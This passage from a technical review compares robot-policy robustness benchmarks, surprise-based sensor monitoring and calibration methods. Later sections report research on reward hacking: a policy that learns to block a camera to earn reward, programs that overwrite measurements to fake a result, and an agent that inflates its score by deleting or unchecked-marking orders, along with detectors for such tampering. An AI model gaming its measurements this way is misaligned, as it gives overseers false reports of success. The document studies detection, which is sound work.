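The formula also assumes independent trials, but trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on confidence intervals. For an average over 168,000 simulated episodes, treating every episode as independent gave a 95 per cent interval of 76.5 to 76.9 per cent. Treating the 40 tasks as the independent units gave 74.2 to 78.9 per cent, about twelve times as wide. So 290 trials of one task could show that a new camera worsens performance on that task, but not how it affects other tasks.

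### What robustness benchmarks vary

Several benchmarks run tests like these in simulation, using the LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven factors: the scene camera, lighting, "sensor noise", background, object layout, instruction and the arm's starting pose. The table gives success rates in per cent for the three factors most directly related to the sensor.

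| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | "Sensor noise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 73.0 | 75.8 |

The first two rows show how a second camera can hide an assumption. Both versions did almost equally well under normal conditions, but performance dropped twice as much in the version without a wrist camera when the scene camera changed.

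The "sensor noise" in *LIBERO-Plus* consists of motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, fog and the distortion of textured glass. None of these is the random noise that photons and electronics produce, and blur is closer to a loss of resolution. The benchmark's difficulty levels are set by how many of four policies solved a task, not by degrees or millimetres, so an engineer cannot tell from them how far a camera can move before a policy fails.

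Scores have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent across all seven factors, compared with 69.6 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT in the original study, but says that its method alone does not resolve viewpoint changes.

*LIBERO-RIG* is closer to a sensor-swap test, because it keeps each task fixed and changes only the robot's hardware and set-up, by stated amounts. It varies eleven properties, each at five strengths. Eight policies succeeded in 93.2 per cent of episodes with no change. Averaged over the eleven properties, their success rate fell to 76.7 per cent at the middle strength and 50.9 per cent at the highest. The next table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT after further training on the variations from *LIBERO-Plus*.

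| What changed | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Scene camera's position | 74.2 | 59.0 | 78.7 | 29.5 |
| Scene camera's field of view | 92.9 | 87.4 | 92.2 | 65.8 |
| Wrist camera's mount | 67.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
| Camera-to-arm calibration | 75.1 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 96.8 |
| Control rate | 84.6 | 66.1 | 65.3 | 55.7 |
| Noise in the reported hand pose | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.7 |

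The extra training helped OFT-Plus only with changes to the scene camera. It made no clear difference for changes to the wrist camera, which that training had not varied, or for the calibration error, which rotates the robot's movements without altering the image. A benchmark that moved only the scene camera would have made OFT-Plus look generally robust. X-VLA shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because it outputs target positions instead of relative movements and can correct the remaining error at each step.

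Cui and colleagues also checked whether the tasks were still possible after each change, so that they could attribute failures to the policy. For the camera changes, they replayed a human demonstration and looked for the relevant objects in every frame. A required object never appeared in 5 per cent of episodes, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23 per cent on one set of tasks in which every required object did appear. For the calibration error, they replayed demonstrations with the rotation undone, and these succeeded about as often as usual. For the control rate, they first replayed commands without feedback, which wrongly suggested that even mild changes made the tasks impossible. They replaced this check with a controller that rereads the arm's position at every step.

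Two benchmarks can give different results for the same property. In *LIBERO-RIG*, noise in the reported hand pose had almost no effect on success when it affected only what the policy received. The same noise in the arm's own controller, at 2 centimetres, reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success from 96 to 47 per cent. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also added noise to the hand pose the policy received, but its seven policies kept only 29 to 51 per cent of their normal success. Both studies tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT.

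The difference may come from the type or size of the noise, or from the test software. Even the least harmful of the 22 disturbances in *LIBERO-MOR*, an extra object in the scene, reduced success to 78 per cent of normal on average. One policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 per cent of normal under mild, medium and strong motion blur. A loss that appears at the mildest level and hardly grows after that could come from another difference between the normal and altered runs. A run with the disturbance set to zero, as in step 3, would separate the two explanations.

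Other tests do include random noise. *StableVLA* (2026) applies shot noise, and one policy's success rate on long tasks fell from 93.2 to 60.4 per cent at the third of five strengths and to 2.6 per cent at the fifth. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (2026) represents low light by adding Gaussian noise of the same strength to every pixel, although real shot noise depends on brightness. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) uses rotated, cropped and shifted images to represent calibration errors. These operations move the whole image together, whereas moving a camera shifts near objects in the image more than far ones.

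The largest gap is spectral response, which *LIBERO-Plus*, *LIBERO-RIG* and *LIBERO-MOR* all leave out. Like RawVLA's tests, they start from images with only three colour values per pixel, which is too little information to predict how a new sensor would respond to different paints. None of the three benchmarks lets an error grow over weeks, and all of them score policies, not reward models. A developer could begin to test a reward model by filming the same attempts with two cameras and comparing the model's scores.

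### Monitoring by surprise

A deployed robot needs a way to notice a sensor fault without a planned test. A world model offers one because it predicts each reading before it arrives. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses the mismatch between predicted and actual readings to decide which readings to ignore.

DreamerV3 keeps a memory h of what has happened so far. From h alone it predicts a range of likely codes z for the next observation, p(z | h). Once the observation x arrives, it computes a second range, q(z | h, x). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when the observation changes nothing and grows as the two ranges move apart:

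surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

With several sensors, the method looks for the combination that gives the least surprise and ignores the other sensors. Training switches some sensors off at random so that the model learns to cope without them. With a single sensor, the method measures how badly the model reconstructs the image without its memory. If the error is more than 5 standard deviations above its normal average, the robot rejects the image and relies on the model's prediction until an acceptable image arrives.

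In a driving simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues disturbed up to five of DreamerV3's sensors with noise, glare, brightness changes or delays. Their method generally kept scores higher than ordinary training, training with added noise, or training with random sensor dropout alone. At least one sensor always worked, so the method could always use a good one. The single-sensor version also scored highest in a lane-driving task.

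They then tested Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a video-generation model, on a video of a robot pouring. When the input frames were disturbed, rejection raised a video-quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures properties such as smoothness and consistency, so the increase does not show that a robot would pour better.

Surprise measures how far an observation departs from the model's predictions, which reflect what its training sensor usually produced. If the camera already had a 2-degree tilt when the demonstrations began, tilted images are normal and cause no surprise. The swapped lens can also go undetected, since cups 150 pixels wide were common in training. A camera on the wrist can reveal the lens error by moving, but a fixed camera cannot. Rule A puts the cup at 0.4 metres instead of 0.6, so when the camera moves 0.1 metres closer, the rule predicts a width of 200 pixels, but the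 image shows 180.

Slow drift can stay below the threshold for months. Suppose the normal reconstruction error averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts the threshold at 1.5. If drift adds 0.01 a week, the average image reaches the threshold after 50 weeks, and the policy may fail long before that. Averaging over 10,000 images would help if their errors were independent, because the standard error would be only 0.001 and the first week's change would stand out. But errors on real images are not independent, and a new tablecloth could shift the average just as much as drift does.

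A real event can be as surprising as a faulty reading, so a method that ignores surprising sensors may ignore the one camera that shows a cup slipping. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) separates the two cases by their effects on other measurements. Suppose the camera shows the cup still on the table after the gripper has lifted, but the wrist's force sensor registers the cup's weight. A wrong camera reading explains both, whereas if the gripper had failed to lift the cup, the force sensor would not register its weight. If the robot measures nothing else that depends on the cup's position, the two explanations fit the data equally well. The paper's method also assumes that anomalies are rare, so it does not cover an error that has been present since training.

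### Detecting measurement tampering

The blocked view in the earlier grasping example is a different problem because the policy's own actions make the reading wrong. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces text datasets for studying such cases. Each example includes a description of some actions, several yes-or-no measurements of the result, and a true answer that the detector never receives in training. The measurements are always right in a trusted set of simple examples, but in the untrusted set they can all be yes when the true answer is no.

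In one dataset, short programs try to steal or protect a diamond in a virtual vault. Three measurements cover the vault's shine, hardness and text description. A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock and overwrite the other two measurements. The researchers wrote these tricks, so no model had learned to tamper with the measurements.

Each detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. One method trains a probe to recognise cases in which the measurements disagree, on the theory that disagreement is a sign of failed tampering. It beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, on stories about an AI that has to make a profit, and on a text-editing task. On the stories, it was still far from perfect, while a detector trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. On the fourth dataset, which asked whether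 a program that passed its tests was correct, no method came much closer than the simple baselines to matching a detector trained on the true answers.

The same idea could apply to two cameras. In the earlier example, the side camera exposed 90 per cent of the attempts to block the front camera, and those disagreements would provide training data for a detector. The detector would still need another cue, such as the arm's movements, to recognise the other 10 per cent.

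Later work has not produced a general detector. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to use a faulty shortcut when it named Bob. They then tested detectors that flag unusual activations. The best method averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on another, and no detector worked on every model and task. Detection usually became harder when they used 32 names instead of two, which suggests that the detectors in the two-name tests had partly been responding to the name rather than the faulty reasoning.

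### Tampering or honest sensor error

An ordinary sensor error, such as one caused by a tilted camera, arises independently of what the policy has learned. Tampering occurs when the policy's actions make the reading wrong and training has favoured those actions because of the reward they earn. Neither requires intent. The difference matters because recalibration can fix the error from a tilted camera, but a policy that has learned to block one camera may learn to block its replacement.

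The score alone cannot distinguish hacking from honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) shows this with a software agent that has to check delivery records. The agent's score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete, so it can raise the score by removing orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. In three scripted episodes, the agent behaved differently but had the same score and the same gap between the score and the truth. In the study, a more capable language model was a better monitor for distinguishing such hacking from honest failure.

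In the robot example, a person could inspect the cup after a sample of apparent successes at several stages of training. With a tilted camera, the share of false successes might stay around 8 per cent throughout. In the blocked-view example, it rises from 8 to 93 per cent as the policy learns to block the camera's view. A rising share doesn't prove that the policy is blocking the view, because the policy may have moved to a part of the table that the camera shows badly. Replaying the suspicious movements with the cup removed would give better evidence. If the reward model still classifies them as a grasp, the movements alone are enough to produce the reward.

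### Reference sensors and calibration records

All the methods so far compare the model with its training data or compare one set of readings with another. Finding an error that has been there from the start requires a comparison with something outside the system. The engineer could place the cup at a position that a separate instrument has measured to within 0.5 millimetres. If the robot's camera has a random error of 3 millimetres, averaging 36 images reduces it to 0.5 millimetres. The difference between the two measurements then has an uncertainty of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.7 millimetres, so a 5-millimetre offset would be easy to detect.

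The reference must be independent, because two cameras calibrated with the same misprinted chart will agree and both be wrong. Zollicoffer and colleagues make a similar point about duplicate sensors on vehicles, since glare or fog can affect both at once.

Metrology adds a record of each comparison: when it took place, which reference the engineer used, what the settings were and how uncertain the result was. If the record covers the period of data collection, it can show whether an error was already there in training or appeared later. The uncertainty budget, another standard tool, lists every source of uncertainty and combines them. For locating the cup relative to the arm, it might contain:

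| Source | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Camera tilt of 0.1 degrees, at 1 metre | 1.7 mm |
| Shoulder encoder offset of 0.1 degrees, at 80 centimetres | 1.4 mm |
| Random error in one image | 3.0 mm |
| Combined (square root of the sum of squares) | 3.7 mm |

Averaging 100 images would reduce the total only to just over 2 millimetres. To reduce it further, the engineer would have to recalibrate the camera or the encoder.

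The budget describes only the sensors, so it works best with a swap test, which measures how much the model's output changes per unit of change in the sensor. The budget gives the size of sensor change to expect and can also set the strengths to test. Cui and colleagues say that even their mild settings do not represent measured drift in real robots, and calibration records could supply those measurements.

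In the table below, "yes" means a method can detect the property's effect on the model. In the last row, it means the method can detect a sensor error, whether or not the model relies on that error.

| Method | Noise | Calibration | Resolution and frame rate | Spectral response | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test with the same sensor | No | No | No | No | More recordings from the training set-up |
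| Sensor-swap test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a second real camera or a simulator that models spectra | Matched scenes, a zero-change run and about 290 trials per setting to detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent |
| LIBERO-based benchmarks | Partly | Yes, for fixed errors | Partly, through blur and control rate | No | A policy that runs in the simulator |
| Surprise monitoring | Sudden increases | Perhaps a large knock, probably not slow drift | Perhaps sudden blur or delay | Perhaps a sudden colour shift | A world model and a record of its normal error |
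| Tampering detection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Several measurements and a set of trusted examples |
| Reference sensor and calibration record | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reference is finer | Yes, with samples of known spectra | An independent reference, regular checks and a record from the time of training |
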